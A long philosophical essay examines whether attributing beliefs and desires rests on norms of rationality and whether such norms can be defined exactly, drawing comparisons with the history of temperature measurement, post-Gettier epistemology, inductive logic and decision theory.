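Zangwill (2009), in *Normativity and the Metaphysics of Mind*, holds that anyone with an attitude is subject to certain requirements, whether or not she tends to meet them, so he can accept any amount of evidence that people are irrational. On his view, wanting tea by its nature makes it rational, to some extent, to intend to get some. Other considerations can outweigh such a requirement. For example, someone who seems to see a dagger has some reason to believe that there is a dagger in front of him, but he shouldn't believe it if he knows he is hallucinating.

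Zangwill distinguishes a strong version of his view, on which wanting tea is being subject to certain requirements, from a weak version, on which desire has some other nature that explains the requirements. He defends the weak version, since we ordinarily think that Ana is subject to the requirement *because* she wants tea. But he also says that on the weak version an attitude's nature is not itself normative. If so, a philosopher could say what wanting is without mentioning norms, and the norm claim would not support the indefinability claim.

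Jacob illustrates the difference with an example from Fred Dretske. Someone who deliberately kills another person without any excuse ought to be punished, but a pathologist can describe a killing in purely natural terms. Murder is different, because in a world without laws or morality there could be killings but no murders. Wanting is like killing on Zangwill's weak version, and more like murder on Wedgwood's account.

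Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) gives norms a social origin. *Wherein Lies the Normative Dimension in Meaning and Mental Content?* (Engel 2000) explains that, for Brandom, a speaker who makes an assertion takes on a commitment. If Ana says that the tea is in the left-hand cupboard, she commits herself to its being in a cupboard, and others can ask what entitles her to say so. Speakers keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements, and a sentence or thought gets its content from its place in this practice. On Brandom's view, the practice is "norms all the way down" and cannot be reduced to regularities in what people do.

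Brandom's account fits assertions better than goals. In *Self Knowledge and Resentment*, Bilgrami (2006) points out that "desire" is ambiguous. The desire to smoke a cigarette may be an urge or a commitment, which involves thinking that one *should* smoke. A person who gave up smoking three days ago may have the urge without the commitment. The urge is still a goal in the broad sense, since it favours an outcome and may lead her to act. Brandom's account also seems to leave out the goals of infants and cats, who do not keep track of commitments.

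### Rey's reply and the problem of guidance

Rey objects that nobody has a unified account of rational standards, so it is unclear what supposedly constitutes the attitudes. He adds that psychologists often use attitudes to explain things that are not rational, including systematic fallacies, brute physical responses and "arational" actions. Rosalind Hursthouse, who introduced that term in 1991, gave the example of a woman who gouges the eyes out of a photograph of someone she hates. The woman does not think this will achieve anything. A blush is a simpler case. Ana's belief that people are staring at her can make her blush without giving her a reason to blush.

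These cases show that attitudes have effects they don't justify, which Davidson accepted. They do not show that a state could be hatred or belief if *none* of its effects made sense. Rey's more important argument is that normativists have mistaken connections between concepts for norms. Nobody would call a married man a bachelor, but this is not because bachelors ought to be unmarried. Similarly, perhaps the meaning of "and" is the only reason we would not say that Ana believed the tea and the sugar were on the left if she had no tendency to believe that the tea was. The inference is also a good one, but that is not part of the explanation.

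Rey then needs another way to separate the inferences that belong to a concept from those that merely accompany it. He proposes to get this from a substantive theory of what words mean. If that theory succeeded, Wedgwood's norms would be unnecessary, but nobody has supplied it yet, so of the two, only Wedgwood currently has an answer to Kripke's problem.

Glüer and Wikforss, who think that rules for thinking must be able to guide a thinker, raised a different objection in "Against Content Normativity" (2009). Suppose there is a rule that Ana should believe the tea is on the left only if it is. To apply the rule, she has to work out where the tea is, but by then she already has a belief about it, and following the rule just means believing what she already believes.

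Rules of coherence avoid this problem, because Ana can notice that two of her beliefs conflict without knowing which is true. But if she needs attitudes with content to follow a rule, she needs further rules to give those attitudes their content, and so on without end. If she can follow a rule without such attitudes, then she just reasons in a certain way, and it is unclear what saying that she follows a rule adds.

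Zangwill can reply that a norm need not guide the person it applies to. It is irrational to fear something one does not think dangerous, even though people cannot control their fears at will. The norms of biological function do not guide anything either. Another reply is that people can respond to reasons without thinking about rules. Engel cites an example from Christopher Peacocke, in which someone comes home, sees that his wife's car is missing and concludes that she is out. He drops that conclusion when he remembers that she may have taken the car to the garage. He has responded correctly to his evidence without thinking about his own beliefs.

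These replies stop the regress, but it remains unclear what the rule adds. The husband and a homing torpedo both correct themselves, so a normativist has to explain why his correction involves a norm and the torpedo's does not. Calling his correction *rational* only repeats the claim that it involves a norm.

### What measuring length assumes

In *Mental Events*, Davidson compares ascribing attitudes to measuring length, which is possible only if "longer than" is transitive. Suppose someone measures three rods and finds that *A* is longer than *B*, *B* longer than *C*, and *C* longer than *A*. She will suspect her tape measure, or wonder whether a rod expanded in the sun between readings. If she gets the same result after every possible check, she should conclude that these objects do not have lengths, rather than that they have violated a norm.

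An interpreter who finds that Ana's preferences run in a circle does much the same. He considers whether he has misunderstood her or she has changed her mind. If neither is true and he finds such circles in everything she does, he may conclude that these states are not preferences. On this reading, coherence is a condition for using the scale and places no obligation on Ana.

The comparison with length is not exact, because length allows no exceptions, whereas people remain recognisable agents despite lapses in coherence. We also criticise people for these lapses, which might be evidence of a norm, but the criticism could have another source. For example, we can criticise someone who keeps paying to swap drinks in a circle for wasting money, without supposing that the concept of preference contains an *ought*.

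Timothy Schroeder's *Donald Davidson's Theory of Mind is Non-Normative* (2003) supports the measurement reading by distinguishing between how a norm sorts cases and what gives the norm its force. One way to apply the distinction is to imagine that nobody has any reason to be coherent. Davidson's interpreter could still sort patterns of attitudes into coherent and incoherent ones and pick the interpretation that made Ana most coherent, so every ascription would stay the same. If so, Davidson's theory uses only the way the norm sorts cases.

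Davidson's defenders sometimes appeal to the necessity of rational principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument of this kind by Jaegwon Kim (1985), which one can state in five steps:

1. If Ana believes that it is raining, and that the path is wet if it is raining, then she believes that the path is wet. Kim holds that basic principles like this are necessary, because we cannot make sense of someone who has the first two beliefs but not the third.
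2. The laws of physics are contingent, meaning that they could have been different.
3. Suppose there were strict laws linking attitudes to brain states, so that Ana had the first two beliefs exactly when her brain was in state *P*₁, and the third exactly when it was in state *P*₂.
4. Anyone could then swap the beliefs for the brain states in the principle about beliefs, and derive a physical law that *P*₁ brings *P*₂ with it. Anyone could also start from the physical law and derive the principle.
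5. A necessary principle would then explain a contingent law, or the reverse, and one of them would lose its proper status. So there are no such strict laws.

The main defect is in the first step. If the principle is purely normative, it covers only what Ana *should* believe, so it cannot yield a law about which brain states occur together. If it describes what she *does* believe, it is too strict, since people sometimes fail to draw conclusions. It would then also be a strict psychological law, which Davidson rejected along with strict laws linking minds to brains. He could therefore avoid the contradiction by rejecting the principle and keeping the laws that link minds to brains.

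The encyclopedia entry suggests that Kim could repair the argument by adding "other things being equal" to the principle. But it is doubtful whether one can swap terms this way inside a claim about necessity. Eight is necessarily more than seven, and the number of planets is eight, but there did not have to be more than seven planets.

Even if the repair worked, Kim would have shown that principles about attitudes are necessary in a way that physical laws are not, but not that these principles are norms. Davidson thought that basic physical concepts such as *object* and *event* also have principles that hold in every possible world, and nobody infers from this that objects ought to obey them.

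### Explaining an action without approving of it

In *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative*, Grüne-Yanoff (2008) argues that we can explain what people do while describing them as reasoning badly. One of his examples is a wishful thinker who believes that if *p* is true, so is *q*, badly wants *q* to be false, and concludes that *p* is false. If she keeps denying obvious facts, this pattern of reasoning makes her denials intelligible without making them reasonable.

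Another example comes from southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The proportion of mothers who never breastfed differed by up to 30 per cent between neighbouring regions, and infant deaths differed in proportion. The villagers could have noticed that more babies died where mothers did not breastfeed, but they followed local custom. A few may have had a reason to conform, since one woman who moved to Bavaria from the north was condemned and threatened for breastfeeding. Grüne-Yanoff thinks most of the mothers simply copied those around them, and that copying explains what they did even though it was a bad way to decide.

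He concludes that an explanation has to be intelligible but need not present the agent as rational. It must derive the action from the person's attitudes by a general rule, and the rule must not allow everything. He illustrates this with "tonk", a joke connective invented by the logician Arthur Prior. Its rules let one infer "*p* tonk *q*" from *p*, and *q* from "*p* tonk *q*", so anyone who reasons with "tonk" can get from any belief to any other. Such reasoning would fit whatever Ana did, so ascribing it to her would explain nothing.

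These are norms, but they apply to the person giving the explanation. They are standards for building a useful theory, like those a chemist follows. Norms of rationality concern how Ana should think, and would apply to her even if nobody tried to explain her. Grüne-Yanoff also notes that no norm of rationality ranks consistently bad reasoning above reasoning with no pattern, yet only the consistently bad reasoner is intelligible.

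He makes a similar reply to Davidson's comparison with length. Davidson thought that intransitive preferences would lose their connection with choice, but the philosopher Thomas Schwartz showed in 1972 how to define choices from preferences that run in a circle. Under a rule like his, an agent picks from the smallest group of options that nothing outside it beats. If Ana's preferences among tea, coffee and cocoa run in a circle but she prefers all three to water, she may take any of the three but will not take water. Her preferences still partly explain her choice, even though no set of numbers represents them.

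Grüne-Yanoff's examples are good evidence that we can explain someone's reasoning without approving of it. They are weaker evidence against the coherence claim, because the wishful thinker still understands "if", and the mothers still knew what their neighbours did and how to feed a baby. Grüne-Yanoff himself holds that ascribing both a belief and its opposite to someone at the same time is meaningless. He is stricter here than Davidson, who allowed both beliefs if the person kept them apart.

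Intelligibility in his sense is also too weak to settle what anyone wants. The rule "She always does what she thinks will frustrate her desires" is general and rules out some behaviour, so it passes his test as well as the usual rule does. He replies that researchers can start by assuming rationality and revise the assumption when it fails, as scientists do with other assumptions. But no choice Ana made could show that the assumption was false, because the perverse account would fit that choice equally well. To exclude the perverse account, he needs to assume that desires tend to lead people towards what they want. This assumption is part of the coherence claim, though he can accept it as a fact about desires rather than a norm.

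### Whether anyone has a reason to be coherent

If coherence is a norm in any ordinary sense, people presumably have some reason to be coherent. Niko Kolodny's "Why Be Rational?" (2005) questions whether they do. Suppose a man intends to poison his business partner and believes that he must buy arsenic to do it. If the norm of taking the means to one's ends gave him a reason to buy arsenic, he would have created a reason to do something terrible merely by intending the poisoning.

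John Broome avoids this result by applying the requirement to the combination of attitudes. The man ought to be such that, if he intends to poison his partner, he intends to buy the arsenic. He can meet this requirement by giving up the murder, so it does not follow that he ought to buy the arsenic. Papineau (1999), in *Normativity and Judgement*, compares Broome's point to one about necessity. Necessarily, if John is married, he has a spouse. John is married, but it does not follow that he *necessarily* has a spouse, since he could have stayed single.

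Kolodny objected that people cannot always reason in both directions that Broome's requirement allows. Suppose Ana thinks she has conclusive evidence that the tea has run out, but does not yet believe it. She can reason from the evidence to the belief, but not from her lack of the belief to the conclusion that the evidence is weak. But if the requirement is that she change one attitude in particular, the problem about the arsenic returns.

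Kolodny concluded that there may be no reason to be coherent as such. On his account, Ana feels pressure to believe that the tea has run out because she thinks she has good evidence for it. If she does have that evidence, she needs no other reason to believe it. Broome still thought that rationality is normative, but admitted he could not prove it.

Papineau would look for reasons in Ana's wider values. For example, she might have reason to keep her beliefs consistent because inconsistent ones will spoil her plans. Jacob objects to accounts that make the norms of thought depend on what a person wants. When someone hears barking and cannot help thinking of a dog, she is not pursuing any aim, but her thought is still correct or incorrect. This is a fair point about correctness, but it does not show that she *ought* to do anything. Whether a thought is true is also a separate question from whether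 it fits her other thoughts.

David Enoch's "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) shows why these doubts could matter even if coherence is part of what it is to be an agent. If somebody tells Ana that she must be coherent to count as an agent, she can ask why she should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", who is similar but need not be coherent. Even if she cannot stop being an agent, that does not give her a reason to be a good one. But rules can define a game even for people with no reason to play it, and Wedgwood compares the norms of belief to such rules, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* notes. So if Kolodny is right, ascribing attitudes to Ana does not imply that she has a reason to be coherent, but norms might still define what her attitudes are.

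### An "ought" without force

Laurier, in *What does intentional normativism require?*, thinks most of this debate has focused on too narrow a question. He says a judgement has *normative force* if it cannot be true unless somebody ought to, may or has a reason to do something. "Socrates ought to wash the dishes" has normative force, but "If Socrates ought to wash the dishes, he will be late" does not, because it can be true even if he has no such duty. Nobody could explain what this conditional means without the concept *ought*, however, so Laurier says it has a normative *subject matter*.

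The concept of belief might be like this. Perhaps nobody can explain what a belief is without saying how beliefs ought to fit together, even though calling something a belief does not imply that anyone ought to do anything. If so, showing that Ana has no reason to be coherent would not refute normativism.

Laurier does not claim to have shown that belief is a concept of this kind, and he describes an obstacle to showing it. Suppose that if Socrates believes the dishes are dirty and wants them to be clean, it follows that he has some reason to clean them. If no *ought* or reason follows from purely non-normative premises, then at least one of the two ascriptions must be normative. But the argument can show that the belief ascription is normative only by assuming that the desire ascription is not, and vice versa, so it cannot show that both are.

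Zangwill rejects the assumption that no *ought* follows from non-normative premises, at least for rationality. He thinks that if someone is angry with a neighbour but does not believe the neighbour has done anything wrong, it follows that the angry person is irrational. Laurier remarks that the dispute would be pointless without some version of the assumption Zangwill rejects, because philosophers test whether a judgement is normative by asking whether an *ought* follows from it. Zangwill thinks an *ought* can follow from ascribing an attitude even though the ascription is not normative, but the ascription would be normative by Laurier's test. They could agree about everything that follows from Ana's wanting tea and still disagree about whether to call the ascription of that desire normative.

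The table sorts these views by the four senses of "normative concept", and adds whether a definition of agency would have to mention norms.

| Sense | Views | Must a definition mention norms? |
|---|---|---|
| People follow norms in applying the concept | Grüne-Yanoff accepts this for all explanation, including explanation in physics | No |
| Applying the concept implies that something ought to be so | Zangwill accepts this on his weak version; Kolodny doubts that anyone has reason to be coherent; Papineau traces such *oughts* to general values | No |
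| Norms make the thing what it is | Wedgwood, Brandom and Kim accept this; Laurier thinks it could be true without any normative force; Rey denies it | Yes |
| The concept rests on an idealisation that matches a norm | The comparison with length, and Schroeder on Davidson | No, if someone can describe the pattern in other terms |

### An interpreter who does not accept the norms

Davidson is hard to place in this table. He made the comparison with length, but he also thought interpreters differ from physicists because they must use their own standards of rationality as the measure. In her introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality*, Marcia Cavell says this does not make interpretation merely subjective, because we have no other concept of what beliefs and desires are "really" like.

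To test whether an interpreter must *accept* the standards he uses, suppose that a man called Marco does not believe anyone ought to be consistent or take the means to their ends. But he has a textbook that describes these norms in detail, and he interprets Ana by looking for the attitudes that would best satisfy them. When she opens the left-hand cupboard after seeing the tea go into it, Marco says, as anyone else would, that she wants tea.

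His interpretations would probably be no worse than those of someone who accepts the norms. An atheist can know exactly what a religion forbids, and a commentator who thinks chess is a waste of time may be very good at predicting moves. Engel makes a similar point against Brandom, who held that even an outside observer has to take a normative attitude towards what speakers say. Engel says he can understand how strongly someone is committed to creationism while remaining "quite cold and detached about it". Grüne-Yanoff adds that if Ana thinks she has a good reason, that is a fact about her, and reporting it does not commit anyone to agreeing with her.

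Davidson could reply that Marco has to reason to use his textbook. If he works out that two of Ana's beliefs conflict, he must not then conclude that they are compatible. That is true, but a nurse using a thermometer also has to reason consistently. Davidson could add that Marco would have no attitudes at all if he were not mostly coherent himself. But this only applies the coherence claim to Marco, and it requires him to be coherent, not to think that he ought to be.

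A better reply is to ask why Marco uses this textbook and not one in which people do whatever will frustrate their desires. Someone who accepts the norms can answer that they describe good reasoning. Marco cannot, but he can answer that his textbook describes what people *mean* by "belief" and "desire", much as Rey explains why bachelors are unmarried. Similarly, someone measuring rods uses "longer than" rather than "heavier than" because she is measuring length, and she need not think it better to be long.

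Marco's greatest difficulty is that his textbook may not cover Maurice, who avoids staying at home when it would be cowardly, or someone whose reasons are of a kind that nobody has described. An interpreter who shares people's standards can ask himself whether such a reason makes sense. Stueber (2019), in *Davidson, Reasons, and Causes*, argues that Davidson paid too little attention to empathy in understanding other minds. Marco could try to use empathy too, by imagining being Maurice and seeing what he would then want to do. This takes skill at thinking as other people do, but not approval. A novelist can work out what a miser would do without admiring misers, and a law clerk can predict a judge's rulings while disagreeing with them.

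So an interpreter can use the norms as a measure without accepting them, although he may need an ability that nobody has put into words. If someone could write a complete textbook, a machine could ascribe attitudes without that ability by following the text. Otherwise, Marco would always have to rely partly on his own sense of what people find reasonable, whether or not he agreed with them.

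## Exact definitions of temperature, knowledge and rationality

Nobody could write the complete textbook that Marco needs unless the norms of rationality can be codified. Those who doubt that this is possible often contrast temperature, a descriptive concept that physicists define exactly, with knowledge and rationality, for which philosophers have no exact definition. But physicists did not always have an exact definition of temperature. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how they developed one, and his history suggests that they succeeded only in small part because the concept is descriptive.

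### Checking thermometers without a true one

NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, quotes Edmond Halley's complaint from 1693 that every thermometer maker used a private standard. The obvious remedy was a fixed point, something that always happens at the same temperature, such as the boiling of water. But showing that water always boils at the same temperature already requires a good thermometer.

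Water does not always boil at the same temperature. In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo describes how the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air. The water then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. Scientists eventually got a reliable fixed point by specifying the conditions, including standard pressure and a thermometer hung in the steam instead of the water.

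Fixed points still leave open what happens between them. If a mercury, an alcohol and a water thermometer all read 0 in ice and 100 in steam, then when the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads 44 and the water 26. The NYU notes set out the difficulty, which Chang calls the problem of nomic measurement:

1. We want to know a quantity *X*, such as temperature, that we cannot observe directly.
2. We can observe another quantity *Y*, such as the height of a column of mercury.
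3. To get from *Y* to *X* we need a law, *X* = *f*(*Y*).
4. To test the law we would have to know *X* already.

An interpreter who sees Ana's choices and wants to know her desires is in much the same position.

De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which he thought must settle exactly halfway between the two temperatures. On his scale water boiled at 80, so the mixture should have been at 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol thermometer 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2, and De Luc decided that nature had supplied mercury for making thermometers. But he had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. On John Dalton's theory of heat such mixtures were hotter than De Luc supposed, and on René-Just Haüy's they were cooler.

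In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, without first deciding which type was accurate. If temperature is a real quantity, it has only one value in a given situation, so two mercury thermometers that disagree cannot both be right. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers agreed much more closely. Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities, and their readings stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340°C.

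This did not prove that air thermometers were right, since a thermometer filled with another gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at 320 degrees. Regnault had also used mercury thermometers, which he had just discredited, to correct for the air in the thin tubes of his apparatus. That did little harm, because the tubes held very little air and he was testing whether the final readings agreed.

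Agreement between different kinds of instrument also mattered. Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, several alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which turns a difference in temperature into a voltage. Nobody had shown that any of these worked in such cold, but they all gave about −40°C.

### An absolute scale

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that did not depend on any particular substance. Sadi Carnot had shown in 1824 that the efficiency of a perfect heat engine depends only on the temperatures of its hot and cold ends. In 1848 Thomson used this to define a degree, so that a unit of heat falling by one degree would always do the same amount of work. He revised the definition after James Joule persuaded him that an engine converts some of its heat into work, and does not just let the heat run down as water runs through a mill.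 The new version, from 1854, is

*T*₁/*T*₂ = *Q*₁/*Q*₂,

where a perfect engine takes in heat *Q*₁ at temperature *T*₁ and gives off heat *Q*₂ at temperature *T*₂. If it takes in 400 units and gives off 300, the absolute temperature of the hot end is four thirds that of the cold end.

Nobody can build a perfect engine, so the definition gave no practical way to measure temperature. But Thomson could show that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would give the same values. To find out how much real gases differ from an ideal gas, he and Joule forced them through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would come out at the same temperature, but a real one usually comes out slightly cooler. According to the NYU notes, the resulting corrections to the air thermometer were about 0.04 degrees at 40°C and 0.4 degrees at 300°C.

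Joule and Thomson had to measure this cooling with ordinary thermometers, so their reasoning was still circular. An 1887 method due to Hugh Callendar and Henry Le Chatelier shows why the circularity need not matter. One first assumes that the air thermometer is nearly right, uses it to calculate the correction, recalibrates it, and repeats the calculation. The procedure succeeds if the corrections keep shrinking and thermometers with different gases approach the same values. Physicists later defined 1/*T* in statistical mechanics as the rate at which a system's entropy rises with its energy, which agrees with Thomson's definition.

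Philosophers disagree about what agreement between instruments shows. Realists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains, think that different instruments agree because they respond to the same fact. Chang thinks that an abstract concept like absolute temperature has no exact values until somebody successfully connects it to instruments. On both views, the scientists had plenty of evidence to guide them. They agreed from the start that boiling water is hotter than ice, and the readings of their different kinds of instrument, which could easily have kept disagreeing, came closer together as they improved the instruments.

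### Knowledge after Gettier

In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Gettier Problem and the Definition of Knowledge* (2014) retells his more famous case. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president tells Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it is not knowledge.

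A rule that knowledge cannot rest on a falsehood excludes Smith's belief, which he inferred from one, but it does not exclude the belief in a case that Alvin Goldman published in 1976. A driver looks at a barn and correctly thinks that it is a barn, without inferring this from anything false. But the district is full of barn façades that look the same from the road, and he happens to be looking at the only real barn. Many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn. The case also counts against Goldman's earlier proposal that the fact must cause the belief, because a real barn did cause the driver's belief.

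Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person who knows something would not have believed it if it had been false. The driver fails this test because a façade would have fooled him, and he should fail it. Saul Kripke pointed out that if the real barn is red and nobody can paint the façades red, the driver passes the test for "that is a red barn" but fails it for "that is a barn". Nozick therefore has to say that the driver knows that it is a red barn but does not know that it is a barn.

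Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that the counterexamples will never run out if a belief can meet the extra condition and still be false. One starts with a false belief that meets the condition and adds luck that makes it true. For example, Ana sees a tin labelled "tea" in the left-hand cupboard and concludes that the cupboard contains tea. Her flatmate has filled the tin with coffee, but there is a packet of tea behind it.

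In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson concluded that philosophers should stop trying to define knowledge as belief plus other conditions. Everything red is coloured, but nobody can define red as coloured plus some further condition without mentioning redness itself. Williamson thinks knowledge is similar, but that we can still say a great deal about it. He argues, for example, that a person's evidence consists of exactly what she knows.

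Logicians have also used the concept of knowledge precisely without defining it. In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), Jaakko Hintikka treated a person as knowing whatever is true in every possibility that her information leaves open. Suppose the tea may be in the left-hand cupboard, in the right-hand cupboard or finished. If Ana looks in the right-hand cupboard and finds none, two possibilities remain, so she knows that the tea is not on the right but not that it is on the left. This idealises her, because it implies that she knows everything that follows from what she knows. But it has led to discoveries such as Robert Aumann's 1976 proof that two people who start with the same probabilities cannot come to assign different probabilities to something if both know what those probabilities are, both know that they both know it, and so on. Hintikka's framework takes for granted which possibilities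 a person's information leaves open, though, and this is most of what Gettier's successors were arguing about.

Epistemologists have little to check a definition against except their judgements about cases. That explains these failures better than the fact that "justified" is a normative word, since Goldman's causal condition and Nozick's condition about what a person would have believed do not mention norms, and both met counterexamples just as quickly. Epistemologists also seldom let a definition overrule their judgements, although Brian Weatherson suggested in 2003 that a simple enough theory might be worth keeping in spite of Gettier. People were more willing to revise their judgements about temperature. On a cold day a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one, but they came to accept that the two are equally warm.

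### Partial theories of rationality

Parts of rationality already have exact definitions. The axioms of probability show what was wrong with most students' answers about Linda, and representation theorems show what consistent preferences are like. But the axioms allow Ana to start with almost any opinion about tea, as long as it fits her other opinions. Rudolf Carnap hoped that logic could also determine how strongly any piece of evidence supports any hypothesis.

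Suppose there are two unopened tins, and each may or may not contain tea. There are four possibilities: both do, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. If all four are equally likely, finding tea in the first tin leaves the chance for the second at 1/2, and nobody would ever learn from experience. In 1950 Carnap favoured giving equal probability to each *number* of tins with tea. Two, one and none then get 1/3 each, and the two ways of having exactly one tin of tea get 1/6 each. After finding tea in the first tin, the chance for the second is

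(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3.

This seems more sensible, but by 1952 Carnap had described a continuum of such methods that learn at different speeds, and logic alone did not determine which one to use.

Nelson Goodman found a deeper problem. Something is "grue" if somebody examines it before 2100 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. Carnap's formula therefore supports "the next emerald will be grue" just as strongly as "the next emerald will be green", even if the next emerald is first examined after 2100 and would have to be blue to be grue. Carnap answered that "grue" is not a proper basic predicate because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that whether a definition needs a date depends on which words a speaker starts with. "Bleen" is "grue" with the colours swapped, and a speaker who grew up with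 these two words would need a date to define "green".

An inductive logic needs an assumption about which similarities are real in order to exclude "grue". Lewis's interpreter needed one too, to avoid ascribing bizarre desires. But physicists also need one, since every thermometer reading so far fits a law under which, starting in 2100, mercury shrinks when heated. Grue is therefore a general difficulty for making induction exact, rather than one specific to norms.

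Newcomb's problem, which Nozick published in 1969, concerns action. Ana can take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a clear box that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that Ana would take only that one, and nothing if she predicted that Ana would take both. Evidential decision theorists treat Ana's choice as evidence about the prediction, so they value taking one box at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both at 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Causal decision theorists answer that the money is already in the boxes, so Ana will get $1,000 more by taking both, whatever the opaque box holds.

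Each theory of rational choice is exact, but there are too many of them. People also disagree about Newcomb's problem, whereas Gettier's readers agreed that Smith lacked knowledge. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 31 per cent favoured taking one.

### Arguments that nobody could write it all down

John McDowell argued in 1985 that rationality is an ideal that our conception of it may never match. Suppose an interpreter is baffled by an agent called Maurice and then comes to see the point of avoiding cowardice. The interpreter may have learned that his own view of what counts as a reason was wrong, rather than just spelled out something he already accepted. If such corrections are always possible and unforeseeable, no fixed set of principles will capture the ideal.

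The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that most such cases can be explained more simply: the interpreter has learned something new about Maurice and judged him by the same standard as before. It adds that an ideal so far beyond anyone's grasp might have little to do with how people actually think, whereas Davidson needed people to think mostly as they should. The history of temperature suggests another objection. Thomson's conception of heat was wrong in 1848 and he corrected it, but it did not follow that nobody could define temperature. McDowell's argument shows that we could not be *certain* that a list of principles was final. To show that no list is final, he would need a reason to expect that the corrections will never end.

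William Child argued in 1993 that people have no fixed set of ends. What matters to Ana changes with her circumstances, and even in choosing between theories she has to weigh simplicity against scope without a fixed rule for trading one against the other. On his view, any general principle about what to do is therefore only a rule of thumb. The encyclopedia replies that a strict law about when a match will light would also have to mention a vast number of circumstances, and that a law about choice could include whatever ends the person has at the time. Decision theorists already do this by letting utilities be anything at all. But the reply works less well for theory choice, because simplicity and scope are supposed to be standards for judging Ana's beliefs, so we cannot set their weights just by looking at how much weight she happens to give them.

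Norms can also conflict, since agents with limited time have to break some to keep others. If Ana's guests are waiting and the tea is missing, she doesn't have time to check her logic, search the kitchen and think through every reason for serving coffee instead. Marcia Baron argues that norms of belief can even conflict with practical ones, because a little self-deception sometimes helps people live with what they cannot change. If no ranking of the norms settles such conflicts, each norm holds only "other things being equal", and no set of them determines what Ana ought to do.

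This is the most convincing of the arguments­ against codification, because everyone faces such conflicts.

It is not decisive, though, because mathematicians often work with orderings that leave some pairs unranked. One could define a choice as rationally permitted if no other option does better by every norm. This definition is exact but leaves most of the hard cases open. The conflicts may also come from Ana's limits rather than from the norms, since an agent with unlimited time could satisfy all the norms at once.

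In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam discusses how we interpret people whose beliefs differ from ours. For example, Niels Bohr first thought that electrons follow definite orbits and later gave this up, but we take him to have been talking about electrons throughout. To decide which differences in belief to overlook, an interpreter may have to draw on anything an intelligent person knows. Putnam concludes that formalising interpretation would require formalising the whole of human rationality.

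That may be true of interpreting Bohr, but simpler cases seem to need less. Baker and his colleagues formalised enough to infer where a dot in a maze was heading. If human brains follow computable laws, then some program interprets people as well as we do, although we might not be able to learn the principles by reading it. So Putnam gives a good reason to expect the task to be enormous, but he doesn't prove that it is impossible.

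He came closer to a proof in a 1963 paper on Carnap. Given any computable rule for predicting whether the next tin contains tea, someone who knows the rule can fill each tin so that the prediction is false. The tins then follow a pattern that a computer could generate, but the rule gets every one of them wrong. No computable rule, therefore, can learn every computable pattern. This doesn't rule out an exact definition of a method that learns them all, and Ray Solomonoff published one in 1964. His method gives more weight to patterns with shorter programs. No computer can carry it out in full, and its predictions depend partly on the choice of programming language, so something like Goodman's problem remains.

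### Exact norms and inexact descriptions

Deductive validity is a standard for reasoning that logicians have defined exactly. Under Alfred Tarski's 1936 definition, an argument is valid if no interpretation of its non-logical words makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1929 that, for the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", a fixed set of rules is enough to prove every valid argument, so this norm is codifiable. It is exact even though Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every argument, whether it is valid.

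Georg Kreisel explained in 1967 why we should think that the exact concept matches the ordinary one:

1. If the rules prove an argument, it is valid in the ordinary sense, because each rule is obviously sound.
2. If an argument is valid in the ordinary sense, no interpretation makes its premises true and its conclusion false.
3. If no interpretation does that, the rules prove the argument, by Gödel's theorem.

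The three conditions therefore pick out exactly the same arguments, much as different thermometers came to give the same readings.

Gilbert Harman would object that validity is not a norm for reasoning. If Ana's beliefs entail that the tea is in Peru, she should probably give up one of them instead of accepting the conclusion. It follows from logic that the beliefs and the denial of the conclusion cannot all be true, but not what she should think. This is correct, but it does not help someone who wants to argue from norms to indefinability. The rationality norms that Davidson relied on also leave open which attitude to change. If that disqualifies validity as a norm, it also disqualifies consistency, and the norm claim is doubtful whatever we conclude about definability.

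Many descriptive concepts have never become exact. "Species" is one, and people do not take its inexactness to show that it is normative. In 1942 the biologist Ernst Mayr defined a species as a group of populations that can interbreed with each other but not with outsiders. His definition does not cover bacteria, which reproduce by dividing, and is hard to apply to fossils. Biologists who classify by ancestry often count a different number of species than those who use Mayr's definition.

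### Momentum or fitness

AI safety researchers have had a similar argument, because some of them hope for a mathematical theory of rational agents. In "Realism about rationality" (2018), Richard Ngo asked whether rationality is more like momentum, which has a short equation, or more like evolutionary fitness. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but no short equation gives an organism's fitness in terms of its simpler traits, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo suspected that rationality was like fitness, partly because the intelligence of people, animals and neural networks is so messy.

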